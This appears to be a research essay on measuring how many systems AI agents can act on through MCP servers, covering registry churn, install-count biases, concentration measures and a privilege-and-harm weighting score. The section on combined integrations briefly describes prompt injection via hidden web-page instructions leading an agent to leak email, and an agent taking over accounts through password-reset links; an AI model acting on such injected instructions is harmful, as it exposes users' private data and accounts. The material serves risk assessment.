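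Measuring reach would therefore require a count of the distinct services behind the servers, which nobody appears to have published. The closest substitute comes from Tang and colleagues, who used language models to sort over a million tools into 58,915 capabilities. Tools share a capability if they perform the same operation on the same kind of resource. Each capability has roughly 20 tools on average, and 98.5 per cent of tools have at least one alternative. Yet nearly a quarter of the capabilities depend on a single tool, as the obscure systems in the example do.

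The number of capabilities can be higher or lower than the number of services. Searching, sending and deleting mail are three capabilities of one service. Tools for two competing payment companies may share a capability, although an agent that can use both can move money in two systems. The sorting is also imperfect. In a checked sample, 85 per cent of pairs with the same capability were comparable. It would be more direct to extract the addresses of the APIs that each server calls from its code and count the distinct services they belong to. Researchers already have the code for more than 100,000 projects, but the method would not work for remote servers whose owners keep the code private.

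### Changes under a fixed name

A server that keeps working may still change. Bharti tracked the official registry's entries and found that 11.9 per cent changed in some way within 30 days. The figures for three separate 30-day periods were 11.4, 11.9 and 12.3 per cent.

The same servers change repeatedly. Among 18,748 servers with enough observations, Bharti recorded 15,805 changes, but only 4,652 servers changed at all, and the most active 5 per cent made 61 per cent of the changes. The common shortcut of extrapolating from a daily rate therefore gives much too high a figure for the share of entries that change within a month. On a typical day, about 1.47 per cent of entries changed. If every entry had that chance of changing each day, independently of its past, the share that changed at least once in 30 days would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰, or about 35.8 per cent. Estimating the lifetime of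 servers from a daily rate risks the same mistake.

Most of these changes have little bearing on what agents can reach. A new version number counts as a change, and only 3.3 per cent of entries had a new description within 30 days. A server's tools can also change without any change to its entry, because the registry doesn't record them. Liu and colleagues examined the published versions of 515 servers and found that 32.5 per cent of the tools in the first version had changed by the latest and 22.1 per cent were gone. Servers also tended to gain tools from one version to the next, as Google's Gmail server did.

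The most serious change is a new operator. Kraishan found 370 servers at a new host under the same registry name, or 4.2 per cent of the 8,900 with more than one published version. Most of these moves may have been routine, but the registry entry would look the same if an attacker had taken over the name. A client that follows the new address sends its requests, and possibly its user's credentials, to whoever runs the new host. The 4.2 per cent understates how often remote servers move, because the 8,900 include servers that have no web address.

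### If the dead share stayed the same

Dead entries don't distort measurements of growth as long as their share of listings is stable, because listings and working servers then grow at the same rate.

The condition is demanding, however, because publishers rarely remove dead servers from the official registry. Suppose the registry contains N servers, of which W work. New servers arrive at a rate of g per week relative to N, all of them working, and a fraction δ of the working servers fails each week. The number of working servers then changes by gN − δW. For the working share to stay constant, W must grow at the same rate as N, so gN − δW must equal gW. This gives

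W / N = g / (g + δ)

The share of servers that work therefore stays stable only if the growth rate does. Between 28 July and 28 August 2026 the official registry grew by about 6.6 per cent a week. If servers failed at 3 per cent a week, the net rate of loss that Liu and colleagues measured on Smithery, the working share would settle at about 69 per cent. If growth then slowed to 1 per cent a week, the share would fall gradually towards 25 per cent, and for some time the number of working servers would fall while the total count rose. The 3 per cent rate is illustrative, since the loss on Smithery may not apply to the registry, but working servers would decline in the same way at any failure rate above zero if growth slowed enough.

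The official registry is shifting from local to remote servers. If the two types fail at different rates, this shift will also change the overall share of servers that work, even if the working share within each type stays the same.

Repeating Afsar's sampling every few months would show whether the share of local npm servers that work is stable. With two samples of 400, a difference of less than about seven percentage points could be due to chance, so detecting a slower decline would require larger samples or several rounds. Remote servers would need their own random sample and several connection attempts on different days, so that a server on a laptop switched off overnight isn't counted as abandoned.

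## How use is spread across integrations

A server can work properly and still have no users. Stronger evidence of use is harder to get. From weakest to strongest, the kinds of evidence are stars on the server's repository, visits to its page, installs of its package, accounts connected to it, and calls to its tools.

### Stars and page visits

A star takes one click and shows at most that somebody noticed a repository. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) describes projects that fake stars to look successful, developers who fake them to impress employers, and attackers who fake them to promote malware. Stars can help filter out repositories that nobody has noticed, which is how Stein used them, but they are a poor basis for ranking servers.

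Page visits measure people's interest. PulseMCP, a server directory, combined search and traffic data to estimate that MCP servers get about 18 million views a week, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*. Someone who views a server's page may be deciding whether to install it. Once it is installed, an agent can call the server thousands of times without anyone visiting the page again.

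### What an install count includes

Most local servers come as packages from npm or its Python equivalent, PyPI, and both log downloads. The post *numeric precision matters*, on npm's discontinued blog, explains that a package's download count is the number of times npm successfully sent out the package file. This includes downloads by automated build servers, robots that download every package for analysis, and mirrors, which are sites that keep their own copies of npm's packages. PyPI doesn't display download counts, partly because they are inaccurate, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*.

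Caches make download counts too low. A developer who starts the same server on a laptop every morning usually downloads it once, because the package manager keeps a copy. An agent in a new virtual machine has no copy and downloads the server again. The developer could use the server every day for a year and add one download, while someone who starts 20 cloud sessions in an afternoon could add 20.

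Nobody knows what share of downloads is automated. PyPI's logs have a field that marks downloads from continuous integration, the builds and tests that run automatically when developers change their code. In the Python forum thread *PyPI downloads statistics and continuous integration*, a developer reports that the marked share was 10 to 30 per cent for the web package Wagtail and 20 to 50 per cent for another, FastAPI. The field probably misses a lot of automation. In *PyPI in the face*, Estève found that only 10 to 15 per cent of downloads of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, had the mark. But more than half went to machines running Amazon's versions of Linux, which suggests automated cloud jobs.

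It is risky to estimate the number of users from downloads. Scikit-learn has about 100 million downloads a month and 1.2 million visitors to its website, or about 80 downloads per visitor. PulseMCP estimates that local MCP servers had 67 million downloads in April 2026. Nordic APIs divides this by roughly 50 million developers worldwide and concludes that a single developer downloads more than one server a month. At scikit-learn's ratio, 67 million downloads would correspond to about 800,000 people. That ratio may not apply to MCP servers, but if it does, far fewer people download them than the 50 million Nordic APIs assumes.

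Cloud downloads also make it hard to tell where users are, because the address recorded is the data centre's. Stein traced about half of the PyPI downloads of servers with action tools to addresses in the United States, but some of the users may be on other continents.

Small download counts are the least reliable. In March 2025, skore, a new Python package, had 2,214 downloads in Estève's figures. Mirrors made 771 of them, more than any other source, while the two main installers, pip and uv, together made 642. PyPI Stats, a site that publishes download figures, leaves known mirrors out of its breakdowns because they are not end users. Mirrors copy each new version, so a developer can raise a package's count by releasing often. One server in Sinha's census had 1,175 versions. If 30 mirrors copied every version, they would produce about 35,000 downloads even if nobody used the server.

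People can also use a package for reasons unrelated to MCP. AgentMarketIndex gives the examples of `color-space` and `e2e`, generic packages that other software depends on. Two MCP listings happen to name these packages, and the index's ranking credits those listings with every download.

### What an install count omits

Install counts leave out the use of remote servers, which need no package, connectors that users switch on inside a chatbot, and servers that developers run directly from source code. Stein found install data for only 3,854 of his 19,388 servers. AgentMarketIndex has counts for 24,806 of its 78,140 listings and treats use of the other 53,334 as unknown, which is safer than treating it as zero.

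Stein suggests that installs may mostly reflect developers trying out tools and may be a poor guide to routine work, so he relies on trends and relative shares. Even trends are reliable only if the set of packages stays constant. Monthly installs of his matched servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. PulseMCP's estimate for April is nearly five times as high. Much of that gap must come from differences in coverage, since four-fifths of Stein's servers had no install data.

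The largest figure for MCP is for downloads of software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries developers use to build servers and clients. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report more than 700 million SDK downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. More than 4.5 billion of the 5 billion downloads to date came in the past year. The monthly chart covers the Python, TypeScript and Ruby kits, plus C# and Rust where monthly data exist.

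SDK downloads measure how much MCP software people and machines are building and installing. Unlike counts of listings, they include private servers. But each installation of a server, client or larger program that supports MCP usually downloads an SDK too, and the total doesn't show which systems the software connects to. The nearly eightfold rise is therefore good evidence that MCP activity grew, but not that agents can act on eight times as many systems.

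### Which servers people install

Companies' own servers get a much larger share of installs than of tools. Stein calls a server official if one of two well-known lists marks it as published by a registered company, such as PayPal, Stripe or GitHub. Official servers had 5 per cent of the tools (8,469 of 177,436) but 58 per cent of the installs between November 2024 and February 2026 (45 million of 78 million). Users may trust official servers more, and companies may also install them automatically at scale. Most official servers give access to the publisher's own service, but some give access to a wider environment, such as Microsoft's Playwright server, which controls a web browser.

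Installs are also more concentrated by subject. Stein had a language model assign each tool to one of twelve kinds of work, based on a US government database of occupational tasks. He checked whether installs are representative by comparing them with Smithery's use counts for January to August 2025, which include servers that Smithery makes available remotely.

| Kind of work | Published tools | Server installs | Server uses on Smithery | Tool uses on Smithery |
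|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and IT | 67% | 90% | 65% | 75% |
| Business, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% | 7% | 15% |
| Science and technical analysis | 5% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Art and culture | 3% | under 1% | 3% | 3% |

Software and IT have the largest share in every column, but their lead is much smaller on Smithery than among installs. Science and technical analysis made up 23 per cent of server uses on Smithery and only 3 per cent of installs. Developers are more likely than other people to install packages, so install counts probably overstate software's share of what agents do. Some of the difference may come from timing, because the install data continue for six months after the Smithery data end. Stein reports in his main text that software and IT account for 80 per cent of Smithery uses. That figure matches neither column of his appendix, but all three figures are below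 90 per cent.

The tool-level figures depend on the strong assumption that each use of a server is one use of every tool on it. Someone who uses a calendar server only to look up meetings would also add one use to the count for its tool that deletes them. The same assumption underlies Stein's estimate that action tools' share of installs rose to 65 per cent.

### Measuring concentration

The top-*k* share is the share of all use that goes to the *k* most-used integrations. In Stein's data, the top 1 per cent of servers had 79.3 per cent of npm downloads and 42.9 per cent of PyPI downloads. AgentMarketIndex's ranking of 5 December 2026 has 99.1 million installs over the previous 30 days. Its top 200 listings, fewer than 1 per cent of those with a count, had 84.9 per cent of them, and the top ten had 65.0 per cent. (AgentMarketIndex gives the top ten 76.6 per cent, but that is their share of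 the installs of the top 200.)

The other 24,606 listings averaged about 600 installs each. The mirrors alone added more than that to skore's count in March 2025, so many of these listings may have no users.

A top-*k* share depends on the choice of *k* and ignores how use is divided within the top group. The effective number of integrations avoids both problems:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

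Here s₁ is the first integration's share of all use, s₂ the second's, and so on. If ten integrations have equal shares, the effective number is ten. If one has 91 per cent and the other nine have 1 per cent each, it is 1.2. The sum of the squared shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure market concentration.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds and downloads open AI models, uses this index alongside the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 for maximum inequality. The index is the better choice for MCP servers because it emphasises the largest participants. The Gini coefficient compares all participants equally, so it would depend heavily on thousands of tiny, unreliable counts.

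The published top ten are enough for a good estimate:

| Listing | Installs in 30 days | Share of all installs | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storybook MCP Addon | 15,066,906 | 15.2% | 0.0231 |
| Firebase | 12,675,280 | 12.8% | 0.0164 |
| Fallow | 9,606,834 | 9.7% | 0.0094 |
| Browser Use | 8,061,974 | 8.1% | 0.0066 |
| Context7 | 4,726,286 | 4.8% | 0.0023 |
| Desktop Commander | 4,621,719 | 4.7% | 0.0022 |
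| color-space | 3,516,183 | 3.5% | 0.0013 |
| e2e | 3,359,441 | 3.4% | 0.0011 |
| Everything | 1,454,932 | 1.5% | 0.0002 |
| SeleniumBase MCP | 1,329,517 | 1.3% | 0.0002 |
| **Total** | **64,419,072** | **65.0%** | **0.0628** |

One divided by 0.0628 is 15.9. This is slightly too high because it leaves out the listings below the top ten. They have 35 per cent of installs, but none has a share above 1.3 per cent, so together they add at most 0.35 × 0.013, or about 0.005, to the 0.0628. The effective number is therefore between about 15 and 16, which means installs are as concentrated as if 15 or 16 servers shared them equally.

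Removing the two generic packages, `color-space` and `e2e`, leaves 92.2 million installs. The same calculation then gives 14.4, which is lower because the most-installed packages that remain have larger shares of the total.

At least two more of the top ten have inflated counts. Firebase's MCP server is included in the general command-line tool for Firebase, Google's app-building platform, and many developers install that tool for other reasons. Browser Use is also a Python library that developers build into their own programs. Excluding these two as well gives 13.9. The ranking is therefore an unreliable guide to which servers lead, but the degree of concentration changes little whichever of these doubtful entries are included. Further down, the AWS and Amazon ECS servers have the same count, 1,289,880, most likely because both listings name the same package and AgentMarketIndex counts its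 installs twice.

Unmeasured servers could change the result more. If they had as much total use as the measured ones, and that use was equally concentrated, the effective number would double to about 32, still far below the 78,140 listings. If developers registered another 50,000 servers that nobody installed, the effective number would not change.

### Configurations and connected accounts

A configuration file shows that somebody has chosen a server and told an AI application how to start or reach it. Tounoussi and colleagues searched public GitHub repositories for such files and found 9,200 declarations, each naming one server in one file. They matched 5,975 of these to servers in their dataset, which gave 5,138 distinct repository-server pairs. Even if every pair involved a different server, only 6.6 per cent of their 78,302 candidate servers would appear in a public configuration. The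 real share is probably lower, since popular servers appear in many repositories.

The search could not find settings on people's own computers, and it covered only twelve standard file locations. Some of the 3,225 unmatched declarations may refer to servers in the dataset. A declaration is better evidence of use than a listing, but it doesn't show that an agent ever called the server.

A connected account is stronger evidence than an install, because the user has granted the agent some authority. Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking system Jira, reports that more than one million people a month use its remote MCP server, less than six months after its general release. More than half of them are enterprise customers, and 44 per cent work outside software teams. An install count would miss all of them, because Atlassian hosts the server itself. The large share outside software teams is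 further evidence that installs overstate software's share of agent use, although Jira's customers are not typical of agent users.

### Tool calls

Atlassian also reports more than five million tool calls every working day, or about five for each monthly user. Nearly a third of the calls write data, for example by creating a work item or changing its status. Over a month with 21 working days, the total is more than 105 million calls, compared with 99.1 million installs of all the servers that AgentMarketIndex could measure. Calls and installs are different units, and one install can lead to thousands of calls, but a server that adds only one to a count can still handle a great deal of activity.

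The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level. That is equivalent to doubling about once a month for seven months. The Foundation gives no absolute call counts, so the January level may have been very low.

The number of calls can also grow without any new systems being connected. A single request to prepare for a meeting may lead ChatGPT to check a calendar, search Slack and email, and open documents in Google Drive. More users, more connected services per user and more calls per request would all raise the total number of calls, but only more connected services could extend an agent's reach.

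The Foundation's other examples use different units. Monthly calls to Resend, an email service, doubled between July and August and passed one million. Railway, which hosts software, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500 per cent over the same period. The Foundation oversees MCP and was promoting a conference about it, so it had reason to pick companies with fast growth.

Call logs can also show which models make the calls. The *MCP leaderboard* from PostHog, a product analytics company, breaks down a week of calls to PostHog's server. Anthropic's models made 64.8 per cent of the calls, with Claude Opus 5.5 alone making 45.8 per cent, and OpenAI's models made 32.1 per cent. Most of these figures rely on agents correctly reporting which model they run on. If the figures are right, a fault in Claude Opus 5.5 could affect nearly half of the calls to this server, which counts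 of servers or installs would not show.

The best public record of individual calls covers coding agents. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) reports on 28.5 million tool calls collected from 635,886 sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform, where anyone can read the logs of public repositories. File operations made up 39.9 per cent of calls, shell commands 37.4 per cent, and operations on GitHub itself, such as reading issues and posting comments, only 3.8 per cent.

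Nearly all the sessions used GitHub's Copilot in repositories with at least ten stars, so the proportions don't apply to agents in general. They do show that the most-called tools can be ones that no registry lists, since file and shell tools usually come with a coding agent. The shares of calls also don't measure consequences, since an agent may read 40 files before making one important change.

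No registry publishes call data, and the companies that publish some of theirs use different units and time periods. As a result, no one can yet calculate an effective number based on calls across the whole ecosystem.

### Tools that nobody has called yet

One objection to weighting integrations by use is that reach includes tools that an agent has never called but could call tomorrow.

The objection is right about tools that an agent already has. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed and Mahmoud, 2026) found that only 37.2 per cent of applications that use MCP servers hold a tool call until a person approves it. In the rest, the model can call any enabled tool at any time. Most applications (77.2 per cent) let users switch servers or tools on and off, but this helps only if users switch off what they don't need.

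Agents often have many tools that they rarely use. *GenericAgent* (2026), a paper that proposes an agent with a small set of tools, reports tests in which four of Claude Code's dozens of tools accounted for 92 per cent of its calls. A tool for deleting databases could be an agent's most dangerous even if it went unused for a year.

The objection is much weaker for servers that are listed but not connected. Nordic APIs cites a survey of nearly 100 technical leaders by the company Zuplo, in which most MCP users had between two and seven servers configured. Somebody usually has to connect any others before an agent can use them, and an agent that can install servers itself may still lack the credentials for them.

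Breadth and concentration therefore need separate measures. Suppose 10,000 agents are each connected to Gmail, and 500 of them are also each connected to a different in-house system. The agents can then act on 501 systems, but Gmail has 10,000 of the 10,500 connections, so the effective number is only 1.1. The count of 501 is needed to assess how many kinds of system agents could damage, because the effective number leaves out almost all of them. The effective number is more useful for assessing where a faulty model update would affect the most agents at once, because it shows that nearly all the connections are to one system.

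A system counts towards the 501 if even one agent has a working connection to it. Install data can help find servers that nobody uses, but not reliably, because mirrors and bots can give an unused package hundreds of downloads a month. A single successful call from a real user's account would be better evidence of use than those downloads.

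## Weighting integrations by privilege and consequence

A plain count gives an agent one point for a weather server and one point for a bank server. If the agent looks up the wrong city's weather, the user can ask again, but £40,000 sent to the wrong account may be gone for good. A measure of reach should therefore give the bank server more weight, though it is hard to decide how much more.

An integration's weight depends on its operation, its credential and the harm it could do. The operation is what the tool does, such as reading a balance or making a payment. The credential determines where the agent can do it, for example in one person's current account or in every account a company holds. The harm depends on what a wrong call would do and whether anyone could undo it. These can vary separately. A tool that deletes files does little damage if its credential covers only an empty test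 folder, while a tool that only reads files can do a lot if they are patients' records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides privilege more finely, into the tools an agent can see, the calls it makes, the arguments of each call, the data it gets back and the authority it passes to other agents. The arguments matter because a payment tool with a £50 limit is a much smaller risk than one without a limit.

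### What the tool does

Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort his 177,436 tools into three classes, based on each tool's name, description and inputs. A perception tool reads data, such as ticket listings. A reasoning tool helps the agent plan, calculate or remember. An action tool changes something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency.

Perception tools made up 50.6 per cent of the total, reasoning tools 13.4 per cent and action tools 36.0 per cent. Most servers mix the classes, and 11,174 of the 19,388 (58 per cent) have at least one action tool. Action tools' share of installs rose from 27 per cent in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. (Stein's web summary gives the starting share as 24 per cent.) Among companies' official servers, the share rose from 21 to 71 per cent.

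The install shares count each install of a server as one use of every tool on it, so the calculation is

action share = (d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + …) / (d₁n₁ + d₂n₂ + …)

where d₁ is the number of installs of the first server, n₁ the number of tools on it and a₁ the number of those that are action tools. A server with a long tool list therefore has more influence than an equally popular server with a short one.

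Counting each install once for every tool on the server can produce a spurious trend in the share of action tools. Suppose a thousand people install a documentation server with two reading tools, and another thousand install a code-hosting server with four tools, three of them action tools. The action share is 3/6, or 50 per cent. If the second group then switches to a rival server with twenty tools, fifteen of them action tools, the share rises to 15/22, or 68 per cent. Yet three-quarters of that group's tools are still action tools, and people may be doing the same work. Dividing each install equally among the server's tools would give a share of 37.5 per cent both before and after the switch. Stein's data would be enough for this calculation.

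Stein read each server's tool list only once, which instead makes the rise look smaller. If a server started with only read tools and gained action tools later, its earliest installs count as partly action.

The starting share is also uncertain, because MCP existed for only the last six days of November 2024 and installs were still few. The share probably did rise, because installs shifted towards servers that control browsers and whole computers, which mostly offer tools for taking actions. The size of the rise is much less certain.

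### Safety labels

Reading a tool's class from the tool itself would be simpler. MCP has four optional labels for this, called annotations. They indicate to a client whether a tool only reads, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether the tool interacts with outside systems.

In Afsar's random sample of local servers, 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8 per cent) had no labels. Developers labelled either every tool on a server (72 servers) or none (122), so whether a tool has a label depends more on its developer than on the tool itself. Among Afsar's hand-picked servers, the unlabelled share was lower, at 41.5 per cent. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found labels on only 325 of 1,856 tools.

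Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested the tool lists of all 9,234 remote servers in the official registry and got 98,291 tools from the 4,838 that returned any. Of these tools, 26.0 per cent had no label. The unlabelled share rises to 47.2 per cent when one publisher is excluded, because that publisher supplied 45.0 per cent of all the tools, each with all four labels filled in.

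A weighted count depends heavily on how missing labels are treated. Without the dominant publisher, 3.2 per cent of the tools in this census declare a destructive operation. Applying MCP's rule that a tool without labels counts as destructive raises the figure to more than 50 per cent. The low figure misses many destructive tools. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 70 per cent of such tools have neither a destructive label nor a confirmation step on the server, with a wide margin of error (43 to 88 per cent). The high figure must include many tools that only read data.

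Even if developers labeled every tool completely and honestly, the labels would not show whether anyone can undo a tool's effects, as Trofimov and Novikov point out. An email tool deletes nothing, so its developer could reasonably label it non-destructive, but nobody can reliably take back a sent email.

### What the credential permits

A single credential can give an agent extensive access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a user who connects an agent to GitHub with an older type of access token that has the broad `repo` scope. The agent can then call roughly 40 tools, including 16 that write data, on every repository the user can access.

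People usually have far more permissions than they use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* finds that 2.4 million users of business applications used 4 per cent of their permissions over 90 days. Oso sells software for managing permissions, so it has an interest in a low figure, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites another vendor's analysis of cloud accounts that found 1 per cent. An agent that acts through a user's whole account also gets the unused permissions. It can find a tool for deleting customer records in its list on the first day, even if the user has had the right to delete them for years without noticing.

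Credentials can also stay valid after people stop using them. Material Security's *The Access You Forgot You Granted* (2026) examined 22,332 applications connected to company accounts through OAuth and found thousands of disused tokens that still worked. Only some of these applications were AI agents.

The type of login a server requires is easier to observe than the scope of a credential. Of the 7,973 live remote servers Zhou and colleagues found, 40.6 per cent required no authentication, 29.0 per cent required a fixed token or API key, and 30.5 per cent required OAuth. *Exposed by Design* found OAuth less often in its own sample, where 380 of 414 servers lacked it.

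A server's login type shows who can call it, but not what a call can do. A server that requires no credential from its callers may itself hold a powerful credential for the system behind it. Zhou and colleagues looked at some of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal server that gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records. Giving open servers a low weight because they need no credential would have missed it. Of the 119 OAuth servers that the researchers could test fully, 81 connected to another service on the user's behalf, so the scopes that matter are the ones on that other service.

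Microsoft rates almost every permission in Graph, its API for Microsoft 365 and related services, from 1 to 4, which provides a ready-made weight for credentials. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares these ratings with the operations that each permission allows. Two permissions that let an agent list and create grants of access to other applications are both rated 4, although one covers 355 operations and the other 11. The ratings help separate trivial permissions from serious ones, but they are too coarse to rank the serious ones.

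Searching servers' code for excessive authority works badly so far. Kraishan's program scanned 14,353 servers for signs of it, such as wildcard scopes, and flagged 127 (0.88 per cent). Only 10 of the 42 findings Kraishan checked by hand were right (24 per cent), which lowers the estimate to 0.21 per cent, or about 30 servers. A wildcard in the code may have no effect if another part of the system restricts it, and simple pattern matching cannot detect that restriction. The program was much better at finding servers that forward a caller's credential to another service, with 33 of 42 findings correct, because that pattern is visible in the code.

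### What a wrong call could cost

Stein estimated each tool's potential for harm based on the kind of job it supports. A language model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks in O*NET, the US government database behind his twelve kinds of work, and each task belongs to an occupation. O*NET also rates each occupation from 0 to 100, based on surveys of how much workers' decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation and finances. Stein calls a tool low-stakes if its occupation is rated below 50, medium-stakes from 50 to 75, and high-stakes above 75.

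Most action tools were rated medium-stakes because they support jobs such as administering computer systems. Finance was the exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern.

The ratings describe a whole job, but a tool may do only a small or harmless part of it. Stein notes that medical tools process images but do not authorize prescriptions, even though both tasks belong to high-stakes occupations. The ratings can also understate the stakes. Stein gives a server that grades students in bulk as an example of a low-stakes action, but a student could lose a university place because of a wrong grade.

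To check the language model, Stein had 14 people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning sort tools or servers without seeing its answers.

| What people judged | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Detailed function, if the class matched | 85% | 0.5 |
| Kind of work, for tools | 74% | 0.57 |
| Kind of work, for servers | 78% | 0.32 |
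| General-purpose or narrow | 72% | 0.3 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The value of 0.32 for the kind of work is low because most servers are for software. Someone who always answered "software" would match the model on about 68 per cent of servers, so 78 per cent is a modest improvement.

The action class has the best figures, and random errors in it would flatten a trend rather than create one. But a few servers have most of the installs, so a consistent mistake about one popular server could move the action share by several percentage points. The stakes ratings are weaker because they depend on matching a tool to one task among thousands, and people checked only the twelve broadest groups. At the more detailed levels, two language models agreed less than 70 per cent of the time.

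Cohere also matched tools to O*NET tasks but applied a stricter test. It used a model to judge whether each tool carries out the whole task, and rejected tools that only inform a person or handle one step. About 18,000 of the 696,291 tools (2.6 per cent) passed. More than a thousand of those matched the same task, which was using software to generate new images.

This figure measures how much recorded work a person could hand over to a single tool, which makes it a measure of automation and a poor guide to risk. An image generator passes the test though it can do little damage to outside systems, while a tool that deletes a database fails because deletion is at most one step in an administrator's job. Agents also combine tools, so they may complete tasks that no single tool could. Cohere calls 2.6 per cent a floor because its data omit companies' private tools. Including those would raise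 the number of matching tools, but it would raise the share only if private tools passed the test more often than public ones.

The most direct evidence about harm comes from real tool calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to assess 998,481 calls made through the company's public API. Of these calls, 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

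Stein's 65 per cent and Anthropic's 0.8 per cent are compatible because an action can be reversible. Editing a line of code is an action, but a programmer can usually undo it. Software engineering made up nearly half of Anthropic's calls, and the sample gives extra weight to agents that make long series of small edits. Still, 0.8 per cent is an average of almost one irreversible call in every hundred, and some agents will make none while others make many.

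Anthropic's researchers could not see whether calls took effect in the real world or in a test, and Claude judged each call without seeing the calls around it. Claude also scored risk from 1 to 10, and retrieving patients' records averaged 4.4, while trading cryptocurrency autonomously averaged 2.2. A score based only on the type of operation would rank trading higher, because trades change something and are hard to reverse.

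### A weighted score

A simple score gives each integration 1, 2 or 4 points on each of the three weights.

| Points | Operation | Credential | Harm of a wrong call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads | Public data | Little or none |
| 2 | Adds or edits | One person's account | Limited or repairable |
| 4 | Deletes, pays or changes permissions | A shared or administrator's account | Serious and permanent |

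The score for an integration is the product of the three, and the score for an agent is the sum over its integrations:

score = o₁c₁h₁ + o₂c₂h₂ + … + oₙcₙhₙ

Multiplying privilege by consequence makes sense because a broader credential makes every operation more serious. An integration that needs a credential but has no working one scores zero. Rival servers for the same system should together count once, or the score would include duplicates as the raw count does.

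Suppose a research agent has forty read-only integrations. Thirty are public sources such as weather reports and exchange rates, and ten are one person's accounts, including mail, calendar and files. An operations agent has only three integrations, which let it pay suppliers from the company's bank account, delete records from a customer database that has a nightly backup, and send mail to customers from one employee's address.

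| Integration | Operation | Credential | Harm | Score each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Research agent* | | | | | |
| 30 public sources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 personal accounts | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| **All 40** | | | | | **70** |
| *Operations agent* | | | | | |
| Company payments | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 | 64 |
| Customer database | 4 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 32 |
| Mail to customers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
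| **All 3** | | | | | **112** |

The research agent has more than thirteen times as many integrations but a lower score. The score also reflects changes that don't affect the count. If an administrator replaces the database credential with one for a single developer's test copy, that integration falls from 32 points to 8 (4 × 2 × 1), and the operations agent's total falls to 88, although it still has three integrations.

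Because credentials are private, a monitor working from public data could calculate only what a server would score with a typical or worst-case credential.

### Combined integrations

Adding up scores treats integrations as independent, so it can understate the risk when an agent combines them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, points out that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined capabilities of all its loaded tools. For example, neither a tool that only reads a mailbox nor a web search tool can leak email by itself, but an agent with both can put the contents of a confidential email into a search query, which goes to an outside company. The agent may do this without the user noticing if it reads a web page in which an attacker has hidden instructions.

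Many websites let people reset a password through a link sent by email. An agent with one tool for reading a person's mail and another for filling in web forms could request such a link, open it and take over the account, even though neither tool has any permission for that website.

Harm can also come from ordinary calls that are each correct. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both calls succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a non-refundable flight. Anthropic's method, which assesses each call separately, could not detect such a failure.

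Combinations of tools are a good reason to keep counting breadth. The research agent has ten private sources and thirty outside services, which makes 300 pairs through which private text could leak. The operations agent has no such pairs, because its three tools don't read private data. If each pair added only 0.2 points, the research agent's score would rise to 130, above the operations agent's 112. Many pairs would be harmless. For example, a weather service that accepts only a city name can't carry much text. Testing every pair would be slow, but the MCP label for tools that deal with outside systems could narrow the search if more developers used it.

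### Other weights

The points are judgements. No measurement supports counting an administrator's credential four times as much as public data, and someone who wanted a different ranking could choose different points. Recalculating the example with other rules shows that this is a serious objection to the weighting.

| Rule | Research agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 points, multiplied | 70 | **112** |
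| 1, 3 and 9 points, multiplied | 120 | **1,053** |
| 1, 2 and 3 points, multiplied | **70** | 57 |
| 1, 2 and 4 points, added | **140** | 30 |
| Highest-scoring integration only (1, 2 and 4 points, multiplied) | 4 | **64** |

If each level is worth the same multiple of the one below, the operations agent stays ahead only if that multiple is at least about 1.8. Leaving out any one of the three weights also reverses the original ranking.

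Real permissions have the same problem. Xu looked for the smallest set of permissions that would let an agent do a given task, counting one set as smaller than another only if the other also allows everything it allows. Xu found several such sets, none containing another, for about 30 per cent of tasks in Microsoft Graph and 3.2 per cent of tasks defined by Google's own groupings. For example, an agent could use either of two permissions to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. One covers 286 operations, some of which write data, in ten services, so an agent holding it could do more damage. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services, so it would let the agent see more.

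Xu then ranked such pairs by the number of operations, write operations, services and administrative operations. At least two of these four measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7 per cent of the Google pairs and 15.7 to 23.4 per cent of the Microsoft pairs.

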